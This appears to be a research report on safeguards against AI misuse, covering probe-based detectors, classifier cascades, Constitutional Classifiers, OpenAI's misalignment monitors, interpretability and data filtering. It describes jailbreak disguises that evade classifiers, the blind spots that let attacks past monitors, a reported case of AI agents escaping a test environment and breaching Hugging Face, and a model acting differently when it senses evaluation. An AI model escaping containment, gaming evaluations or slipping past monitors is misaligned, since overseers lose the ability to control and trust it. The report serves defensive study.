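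- attacks caught: 100 × (1 − 0.0858) ≈ 91
- harmless requests flagged: 999,900 × 0.007 ≈ 7,000
- share of flags that are correct: 91 / (91 + 7,000) ≈ 1.3%

The company would turn away about 77 legitimate users for every attack it blocked. If staff reviewed each flag for five minutes instead, they would need about 590 hours.

The result depends heavily on how rare the attacks are. If one request in 100 were harmful, about 57% of the same probe's flags would be correct. But with only 100 attacks in a million requests, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the flags to be correct. The company could move toward that rate by raising the threshold, but the probe would then miss more attacks.

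A two-stage classifier, or cascade, uses the probe to choose which texts get a second check that takes more computation. In this example, a language model would read only about 7,100 of the million requests. If Flash did the checking and had the same error rates as on ordinary short texts, it would wrongly flag about 21 of the 7,000 harmless requests and correctly flag about 84 of the 91 attacks, so four out of five of the final flags would be correct.

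That is probably too optimistic, because harmless requests that the probe wrongly flags are likely to be harder than average to classify. Flash flagged 14.09% of the harmless security questions in the study. If it flagged the probe's 7,000 false alarms at the same rate, about 990 would remain, and only about 8% of the final flags would be correct. The cascade works best if the two classifiers make different mistakes.

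The cascade in the Google DeepMind study let a text through if the probe's score was below a lower threshold, flagged it if the score was above an upper one, and sent the rest to Flash. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Flash judged only about 8% of the texts, and those were presumably shorter than average, since judging 8% of equally long texts would cost about a twelfth as much as judging them all. Again the margins of error were wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

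A cascade still depends on the probe, because the language model can correct mistakes only on the texts it receives. If an attacker disguises a request well enough that the probe scores it below the lower threshold, the language model never reads it.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic introduced an earlier safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, in 2025. Its first version used separate language models to screen users' requests and Claude's replies. Staff wrote a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what to allow, and generated artificial training examples from it. The rules might permit help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons.

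Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But it raised compute costs by 23.7% and Claude's refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

Further testing found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter the parts of a harmful question through code and ask the model to reassemble them, so that the classifier checking the request did not flag it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, such as by calling chemicals food flavourings, so that the reply looked harmless on its own.

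Tricks that disguise misuse often make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on a test of graduate-level science, and accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the two separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request, so it has the information to interpret the code words if the request sets them up. This improved robustness but took 50% more compute than the previous system.

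They next put a smaller language model in front of the exchange classifier. The smaller model read everything and passed about 10% of the traffic on. This cut costs sharply, but 77% of the remaining cost now came from the smaller model. The final system therefore uses a probe for the initial screening. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

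final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gives a score of +2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. The probe's score suggests misuse, but the classifier's larger negative score outweighs it.

Replacing the smaller model with a probe that uses almost no compute cuts total compute by about 77%. The probe also passes on about 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%. Together these changes reduce compute to about an eighth of the original, which matches what Cunningham and colleagues report.

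#### Training a probe to judge unfinished replies

Anthropic's probe has to work while the model is still writing, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question about fertiliser, and only one moves on to explosives. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, because the same words appear once labelled harmful and once labelled harmless.

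Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving some tokens more influence on training than others. If zₜ is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, then:

influence of token t = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

The sum runs over all the tokens in the exchange, and a token scoring +4 has about 3,000 times the influence of one scoring −4. Training therefore barely penalises a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, but it heavily penalises a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless one. This suits a system in which one alarm can end the reply.

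The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards. It did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier and better than the smaller language model. It worked best when it read activations from every layer, letting about 1.4% of attacks through. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language models did, which would be a serious drawback if it were used alone.

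Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining two language models. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two language models' scores were with each other, so the probe and the classifier were each more likely to catch what the other missed.

#### How much the new system improved

In the published version of the paper, for the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system costs a fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier alone and refuses 0.05% of real traffic. They tested it for more than 1,700 hours. The full comparison shows which changes helped with what:

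| System | Cost relative to previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts to break it | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Smaller model, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

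The probe's clearest contribution is lowering the cost. The final system costs 3.5% as much as the previous generation, which fits Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude, down from 23.7%.

The fall in refusals is harder to judge. Anthropic reports an 87% reduction, from 0.38% for the original 2025 system to 0.05% for the final one. But when the researchers rebuilt the previous generation for their comparison, its refusal rate was 0.073%, and the reduction from that rate is only about a third. The two systems without a probe refused even less than the final system.

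The 0.05% comes from a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In a million exchanges, the probe would pass about 55,000 to the classifier and the system would flag about 500. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the rate for harmless requests could be slightly lower.

For the robustness tests, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $35,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a dangerous area. Participants were given eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

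Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system, after about 30 hours of work, and no attack got it to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. This is encouraging, but one vulnerability is too few for a precise comparison with earlier systems. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate. At the exchange classifier's rate, the chance is about 48%, so the tests provide almost no evidence that adding the probe made the system more robust than the exchange classifier.

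The company also changed the rewards and some of the questions along the way, which complicates the comparison. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with the smaller language model, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The programme had found no universal jailbreak that got that version to answer every question in detail.

Cunningham and colleagues found that ordinary software faults in the surrounding system could let harmful requests through, so some effective attacks did not need to fool a classifier. A developer therefore has to test the whole service as well as its classifiers.

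### Whether a probe is harder to fool

Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. The evidence is mixed and seems to depend on the type of attack.

The selected probe in the Google DeepMind study missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.74%. Many of these jailbreaks change the form of a request without hiding what it is about, so its harmful meaning may still be clear in the activations. That would fit the earlier finding that some jailbreaks suppress a model's refusal signal but leave its harmfulness signal largely intact. The Google DeepMind researchers also cite Youstra and colleagues (2025), who found that probes defended better than language models against attacks written in cipher. One plausible reason is that the protected model has to decode the message to answer it, which makes the meaning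 available in its activations.

Disguising the request as a story worked much better against the selected probe, which missed 42.46% of these attacks, while Flash missed 20.65%. A story changes the apparent subject of the text as well as its wording, so the activations may differ too much from those in the probe's training examples. The probe may also miss these attacks because it checks only the request. Anthropic's system keeps checking while the model replies, when the harmful content may become obvious. The Google DeepMind researchers call training probes on model outputs an important direction for future work.

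These rates could understate the problem, because a real attacker can try again. In the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised each request once, without learning whether the disguise had worked. If three attempts were independent, at least one would get past the probe about 81% of the time and past Flash about 50% of the time. These figures are only illustrations, since attempts at the same request are not independent and repeated flags could lead a provider to close the account.

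The Google DeepMind researchers acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence, and they cite research arguing that doing so may be extremely difficult or even impossible. Anthropic's tests provide better evidence about determined attackers, because people spent many hours trying to break the system and were rewarded for succeeding. But those tests used the probe and classifier together, on questions about weapons. They don't show how well a probe would work alone, or in cybersecurity, where harmful and legitimate requests are harder to separate.

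### OpenAI's use of probes

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has used a cascade of classifiers to detect misuse since at least 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first classifier checks whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject such as biology, and one that takes more compute then examines the conversations the first one selects. Unlike the first classifier, Anthropic's probe looks directly for harmful exchanges and jailbreaks.

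OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a newer system that uses activation probes as its first layer. OpenAI uses it for a different purpose, to detect a model's own unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving people or entering computers without permission. A language model then reviews suspicious activity, and further automated investigators examine the cases it flags before people respond.

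According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI sets its probes to catch as much as possible and accepts more false alarms. It also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company is still assessing whether probes can detect forms of misbehaviour it does not already know about.

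A developer can estimate how much its probes miss by checking a random sample of the exchanges they passed. If a reviewer examined 50,000 out of a million such exchanges and found five harmful ones, the developer could estimate that the probes had missed about 100 in total. A company could use the same method for misuse by people, but the estimate would be uncertain with so few cases in the sample, and it would exclude any that the reviewer also missed.

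According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI skips the probes for its most advanced training runs and for staff use of Codex, its programming tool, and sends this activity directly to the reviewing model. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they would flag too much of it to save much work. OpenAI therefore pays for a language model to check all of this activity, the expense that probes are mainly meant to avoid.

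OpenAI tested the whole system by replaying records of an incident in July 2026, when its AI agents escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached the platform. OpenAI ran this test itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. In a live incident in September, the system detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet. The reviewing model probably caught this, since the most advanced training runs skip the probes.

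## How much understanding the working safeguards contain

Google and Anthropic use probes to detect misuse without having to explain what their models' activations do. When the Google DeepMind probe missed 42% of attacks disguised as stories, the researchers could count the misses, but the probe's coefficients didn't show why they happened or suggest which disguise would work next.

Such a probe may have picked up the model's own representation of harm, or something that happened to accompany harm in the training examples, such as a style of phrasing. Either would score well on similar data, but a probe that relies on phrasing fails when attackers phrase things differently.

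### What a probe learns to recognise

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* recounts that researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's activations contain. If a probe separates harmful from harmless requests, the activations differ between the two groups, but the probe's success does not show which difference it relies on.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open-weight models to distinguish one collection of harmful requests from one collection of ordinary instructions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on unused examples from the same collections, but caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other collections. One probe, on the largest Llama 3.1 model in the study, was 99.4% accurate on data from the original collections and caught 0.4% of the requests in one of the others.

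To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had an OpenAI model change only the dangerous part of harmful requests, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the resulting questions as harmless. That share rose to between 83% and 100% when the researchers reworded the questions so that they no longer followed the pattern of the harmful ones. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

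All the harmful training examples in this experiment came from one collection with its own style, and nothing penalised a probe for relying on that style. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well on the familiar data. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily a probe learns a shortcut than of what activations contain. But probes that use more than the wording can still confuse tone with harm. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) clearly beat word-matching on prompts designed to defeat it, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that only sounded harmful.

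Engineers can also improve a probe without finding out what it reads. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, added a short text after the user's message and applied the probe at the end of that text. Some versions of the text asked the model to classify the message, and others did not. They tested each probe on collections of prompts it had not been trained on. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The table gives the change in AUC in percentage points.

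| Text added after the user's message | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| An instruction to classify it as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Asking the model to choose between two meaningless letters helped about as much as asking whether the message was malicious. Naming the real categories helped further only when the false positive rate had to stay at 1%. The probes on Qwen had little room to improve because they already scored close to the maximum. David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify makes the activations easier to separate, whatever the categories are, and they explicitly do not claim that the probe reads harmfulness. A company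 could therefore use this method to improve its detector without learning more about what the detector responds to.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Training a sparse autoencoder, unlike training a probe, takes no labels, because the network learns to rebuild activations from a large stock of patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations at one token, each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, that the autoencoder has learned, and each f is the strength of that feature at this token. An autoencoder may have from 16,000 to a million features, and training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero for any one token. People, or another language model, then read the texts in which a feature is strongest and label it.

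A misuse detector could in principle consist of a handful of labelled features, which a person could inspect and correct. Researchers also had reason to hope that such a detector would handle new attacks better, because one limited to a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested that hope on detectors of harmful intent. They used the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts. Some harmful prompts used jailbreaks, and some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked the model to count its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections. These included two jailbreaks that were not in the training prompts and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals.

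An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of about 0.999 on the new data. A detector that used only the best autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. Detectors that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

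The team also trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations, the sum on the right of the formula. These probes had a lower AUC than probes on the original activations, by about 0.002 on familiar data and 0.04 to 0.05 on new data. The autoencoder had therefore discarded some of the information about harmful intent.

The autoencoder did contribute to the success of the probe that outperformed it. Early on, the team noticed that one of the autoencoder features that best separated the two training collections responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect those. The researchers removed such clues before the main test. This preparation and the difficult examples in training are probably why the Google DeepMind probe did so well on new data, while the probes of Wang and colleagues failed.

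Smith and colleagues could not say why the sparse autoencoder's features did worse than the linear probe. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines traces of many other concepts. Or the model may have the concept, but the autoencoder failed to find it. The probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, but that did not show which explanation was right. The team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among several.

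Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they picked the best of five standard methods for each task on validation data, then checked whether adding autoencoder-based probes to the options improved the final result. Adding them made results slightly worse when data was plentiful and balanced, and brought no meaningful gain when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In head-to-head comparisons, the autoencoder probes also failed to beat ordinary linear probes when some labels were wrong, and did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

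Kantamneni and colleagues also show that a weak comparison can make a method look better than it is. Autoencoder probes that read only the last token of a prompt beat the other probes on 2.2% of tasks. When they could use the whole prompt but the other probes still read one token, their win rate was 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the other probes also had a good way to read the whole prompt. The researchers caution that success at probing is only a proxy for general usefulness, and that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

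Work from 2026 mostly confirms the gap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data whose true features are known. On F1, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, ordinary probes scored 0.974 and the best sparse autoencoder scored about 0.88. On other artificial data, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features. A new training method in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) improved autoencoders' results on new data, but probes on the raw activations still did better. However, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that ordinary probes can also fail when test data combine familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways, as an inventive attacker's requests may well do.

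One result partly reverses the pattern. The detectors in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) had no unsafe examples to learn from, so they learned from safe text and flagged whatever differed from it. Using autoencoder features instead of raw activations raised one detector's average AUC from 0.692 to 0.806 on the larger models. That is still too low for blocking requests, but the result is relevant to kinds of misuse for which nobody has collected examples. Both this result and the question-mark feature fit the argument in *Position* (2025) that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones.

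### Information that the model does not use

Autoencoder features also let researchers check whether a probe and the model rely on the same information. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a published truthfulness probe to Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's coefficients, and separately by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

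They then removed features from the activations and checked whether the answer changed. Removing features that appeared on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. This is a small preprint about one model and one task, so the percentages are weak evidence about misuse probes, but intervening is the right way to answer the question.

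A detector can work well by reading a signal that accompanies what it detects but doesn't cause it, as smoke accompanies fire. Developers go wrong when they treat such a signal as an explanation. If the model doesn't use the signal, an attacker may also find it easier to suppress without spoiling the answer. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that probes found a direction separating harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models, with only 100 labelled examples of each kind, but concludes that probing "does not isolate a unique computational feature".

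### False confidence from partial explanations

A mechanistic account should do better, because researchers test it by intervening. Even so, Barez and colleagues consider false confidence its most insidious risk. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and announces it has found no mechanism for deception, when one could exist in the other 70%. A team might also inspect the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to some danger and overlook one with a harmless-sounding label. A developer looking for weapons knowledge could make the same mistake if a feature labelled "industrial chemistry" helped the model produce it.

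Barez and colleagues name three inferences that researchers should not draw:

- **From reconstruction to computation.** An autoencoder may rebuild activations accurately by a different procedure from the one the model used to produce them.
- **From sufficiency to completeness.** Researchers may find a pathway that is enough to produce a refusal on their test prompts and miss a backup pathway, or one that operates only in unusual contexts.
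- **From plausibility to faithfulness.** A feature may have a clear and sensible label without playing any causal part in what the model does next.

A feature's label may seem sensible but misdescribe when the feature is active. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature labeled as mentions of living rooms, which detected the phrase in English prompts with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the prompts into French, the AUC dropped to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Tests in English alone would have given no reason to doubt the label, and an alarm that relied on a feature like this would miss the same request in another language.

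Researchers have run into the same difficulty in careful work on very simple networks trained on group operations. In mathematics, a group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third, such as the rotations of a square. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained the networks' method using representation theory, which describes group elements as matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a broader one that covers both.

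These revisions came under favourable conditions, with an exactly defined task and known correct answers. Barez and colleagues conclude that a mechanistic explanation is the best one the current evidence supports, and that other explanations may fit the same observations. A safeguard against misuse therefore needs testing against attackers even if it comes with a carefully tested explanation.

Partial understanding also causes trouble when developers use it to change behaviour. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a model's activations to push it towards or away from some behaviour. To make one, the developer runs the model on paired examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. If h is the list of activations, v the vector and α its strength, the model continues its calculation from:

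h′ = h + αv

In their survey, Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors can prevent certain jailbreaks but often work less well on tasks that are similar but not identical to the original examples. They cite 2024 work by Tan and colleagues on this weakness and infer that the vectors capture surface patterns more than general meanings. A vector that reduces abusive language on a standard test may fail on new slang or in another language. Such failures are easy to miss because the model still produces fluent text and no error appears. Barez and colleagues recommend using steering alongside other measures.

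### Whether partial understanding is enough

Researchers disagree about what to do with methods that are useful but incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe one camp as pragmatic, citing Nanda and colleagues (2025). This camp holds that safety doesn't require a full account of a model, and that researchers should choose measurable tasks on today's models that are likely to matter for later ones and use whatever methods work, including those that ignore the internals. Neel Nanda also worked on the Google DeepMind research that reported negative results on sparse autoencoders.

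The best argument for this view is that it exposes methods that don't help. Sparse autoencoders looked impressive when researchers judged them by how well they rebuilt activations, but much less so once a task allowed a comparison with simple probes. Another argument is the amount of computation that detailed understanding requires. Barez and colleagues report that one kind of tool for tracing a model's computations can take thousands of hours of processor time to train for a model of 9 billion weights, and they consider this intractable for the largest models. People would go on misusing those models in the meantime. Smith and colleagues add that debugging strange failures or detecting deception may need only a decent approximation of what the model computes.

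The camp that Barez and colleagues call ambitious wants a complete account of how models compute. Barez and colleagues cite Gao (2025), who argues that understanding part of a model cannot rule out failures in the parts nobody has examined. Gao proposes starting with loose standards and tightening them as methods improve. Under his standards, an explanation of a feature should let people predict when the feature is active, and a proposed pathway should prove necessary and sufficient when researchers intervene on it. He acknowledges that current tools cover far less of a model than this would require.

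In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms either to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Most working misuse probes achieve a practical goal without knowledge of mechanisms, so they contain little understanding by this definition.

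The pragmatic camp has the better evidence on reducing misuse. A detector that stops most attempts lowers p₁, the misuser's chance of success, even if nobody can explain how the detector works, and nobody has yet fully explained how any large model works. The ambitious camp is right about guarantees, because misusers look for the inputs on which a safeguard fails, and good average accuracy can't show that no jailbreak exists. Systematically blocking all jailbreaks, as Amodei hopes to do, would require something close to a full explanation of the model.

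Barez and colleagues take a middle position. They would generally let developers deploy models that meet clearly defined practical thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes uses, and treat interpretability as one of several layers of defence. They note that researchers have not agreed on whether better training will eventually reduce the need to look inside models.

### Internal evidence in tests of dangerous ability

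Interpretability might also help a developer judge how dangerous a model is before releasing it. Behavioural tests can understate uplift if the wording of the questions fails to reveal an ability, if the model withholds the ability, or if it behaves differently when a prompt resembles a test.

An evaluator can look for hidden ability by comparing a model's answers with its activations. Suppose a model answers 45% of multiple-choice virology questions correctly. The evaluator trains a probe on ordinary science questions to recognise which option the activations represent as true, then applies it to the virology questions. If the probe picks the right option 75% of the time, the model probably has knowledge that its answers don't show. The developer would then have reason to try harder to draw that knowledge out before a misuser does.

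The method is least reliable when the model is concealing something. Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Long and colleagues that a model's representations of truth change when it is instructed to deceive, so a probe trained on honest answers may not carry over. In their own experiment on 800 statements, removing the influential features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". Accuracy was 40% under the instruction to answer falsely, and the removal did not improve it. The researchers had found features that control the answer, but removing them did not reveal the answer the model was withholding.

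According to Barez and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, changed its behaviour when it detected signs of an evaluation, which made the results of established safety tests harder to interpret. Researchers found a steering vector that suppressed this awareness and observed how the model behaved without it, and they did not need to know how the awareness arose. Evaluators can also write more realistic prompts, but they have trouble checking whether the model takes those prompts for real use.

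The published description of this case covers the model's behaviour in safety tests, not its ability to help someone make a weapon, but the same procedure would apply to an ability test. An evaluator could run a set of biology tasks with and without the vector. If the model scored higher with awareness suppressed, the original test would have understated the danger. A lower score would be ambiguous, because the vector may have damaged the model's performance in other ways.

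According to the survey, Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that activations measured before a model is trained further can predict its scores on alignment tests afterwards. This advance warning would be valuable for open-weight models, which anyone can train further, although alignment tests do not measure how much help a model gives a misuser.

It is less clear whether tools for reading a model's internals improve on a good behavioural audit. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams who did not know the goal to find it, which let the researchers compare the teams' techniques. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) found that current tools for reading internals, including activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), gave no clear gains to AI agents that audit other models.

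Internal evidence is also more useful for detecting possible problems than for ruling them out. A signal of hidden knowledge or test awareness gives the developer a reason to run more tests, even if it turns out to be a false alarm. Finding no signal is weak evidence of safety, because the probe may look for the wrong thing or the analysis may cover only part of the model. Barez and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what they examined and with which tools. For example, a developer could write that it found no mechanism for deception among the 10% of components that most affect the output, rather than claim that the model has no such mechanism.

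## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

If tests show that a model can help someone build a weapon, the developer can train it to refuse, or try to produce a model that lacks the knowledge to help. Users may see no difference, because neither model gives a usable answer to a dangerous question. But people with the weights of an open-weight model can remove its refusals, and it will then answer such questions unless it never learned the answers.

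Removing a model's refusals raises p₁, the misuser's chance of success in the formula for misuse risk, as far as the model's knowledge allows. The two altered models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, which complied with most or all requests, are examples. If a model lacks the dangerous knowledge, removing its refusals leaves p₁ close to p₀, the chance of success without the model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Developers cannot correct an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download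 more than 3 million times a month.

A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it takes a lot of effort to undo by altering the model. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. It is therefore useful to ask how much work each method takes to reverse.

### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

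The simplest way to keep a model ignorant is to remove the relevant text before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology that is relevant to biological weapons but mostly harmless in itself. They proceeded in four steps:

1. A language model read 24,453 scientific documents on the subject and listed their key terms.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two.
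3. The strict version of the filter discarded all the others. A looser version, which the researchers used only in the final phase of training, sent them to a small text classifier and kept those it judged harmless.
4. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained, and another on the unfiltered text for comparison.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation that training took, and it required no study of the model's internals.

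To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues published in 2024. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original set, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model never saw the answer choices together, and they compared the probability it gave each one. On this test the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss on general knowledge outside biology or on tests of common sense and reading.

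The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the biology text they had removed. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as the safeguards added to finished models. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, which a company might do for innocent reasons, quickly undid the added safeguards but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

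The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The training took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage several thousand more. They think good training text is the more likely obstacle. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions, and text on truly dangerous methods might be harder to assemble. If so, filtering protects best against people who lack the expertise, and less well against a state laboratory that could write the text itself.

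#### Where filtering works and where it fails

Whether filtering works appears to depend on the kind of knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simple tendencies such as toxic language or for some narrower scientific topics. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that dangerous science requires precise facts, which a model can get only from a small share of documents, whereas it can learn toxic language almost anywhere.

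Filtering may also fail if the developer does it badly. Casper and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues (2025), who found that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The reason is hard to determine because developers seldom disclose how much text they removed. It is also unclear whether filtering could separate offensive hacking from defensive security, since much of the same text is useful for both.

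Filtering training data may work better for biological foundation models, which have no refusals to remove. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on models with up to 3 billion weights that learn from protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models with at least 35 million weights worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models.

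A user can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the abstract of the right scientific paper. The filtered models did poorly without the abstracts but well with them. A model that can search the web could find such material itself.

The researchers reply that a person who can find the information doesn't need the model, so it would give them little uplift. This argument is fair for looking up facts, but weaker for a model that can combine several papers, explain them to a beginner and suggest why an experiment failed. The models in the study were too small to test this, and more capable ones would probably make better use of the text a misuser gave them.

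#### What legitimate users lose

Removing virology knowledge from a model makes it less useful to vaccine researchers as well as to attackers. Refusing all virology questions has the same drawback, but a provider can lift the refusals for users who verify their identity. The provider can't do this if virology was filtered out of the model's training data, because the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

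O'Brien and colleagues point to a way around this for closed models, in which the provider could keep the filtered knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. This fits the credential checks that Wybitul proposes. It relies on the model's ability to use knowledge supplied in its prompt, which misusers can also exploit. With an open-weight model, a vaccine researcher would have to collect the documents herself.

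Filters also remove harmless text. Dangerous passages often appear in otherwise ordinary documents, so discarding whole documents can waste good data, as Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their method removes individual tokens instead. Even so, an experiment with medicine and biology shows that it is hard to remove a model's knowledge of one subject without weakening its knowledge of related ones.

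### Suppressing a subject while the model learns

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models with up to about a billion weights. It compared four approaches, including ordinary filtering, which removed the most heavily medical documents (up to 20% of the text), and token filtering, which removed medical tokens. A third approach combined the filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that alters the activations of a finished model.

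The fourth approach, Glarou and Jaggi's own, filters out the medical documents but uses some of them in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step on the removed text that adjusts its weights to predict that text less well. This requires knowing which text is medical, but not where or how the model stores medical knowledge.

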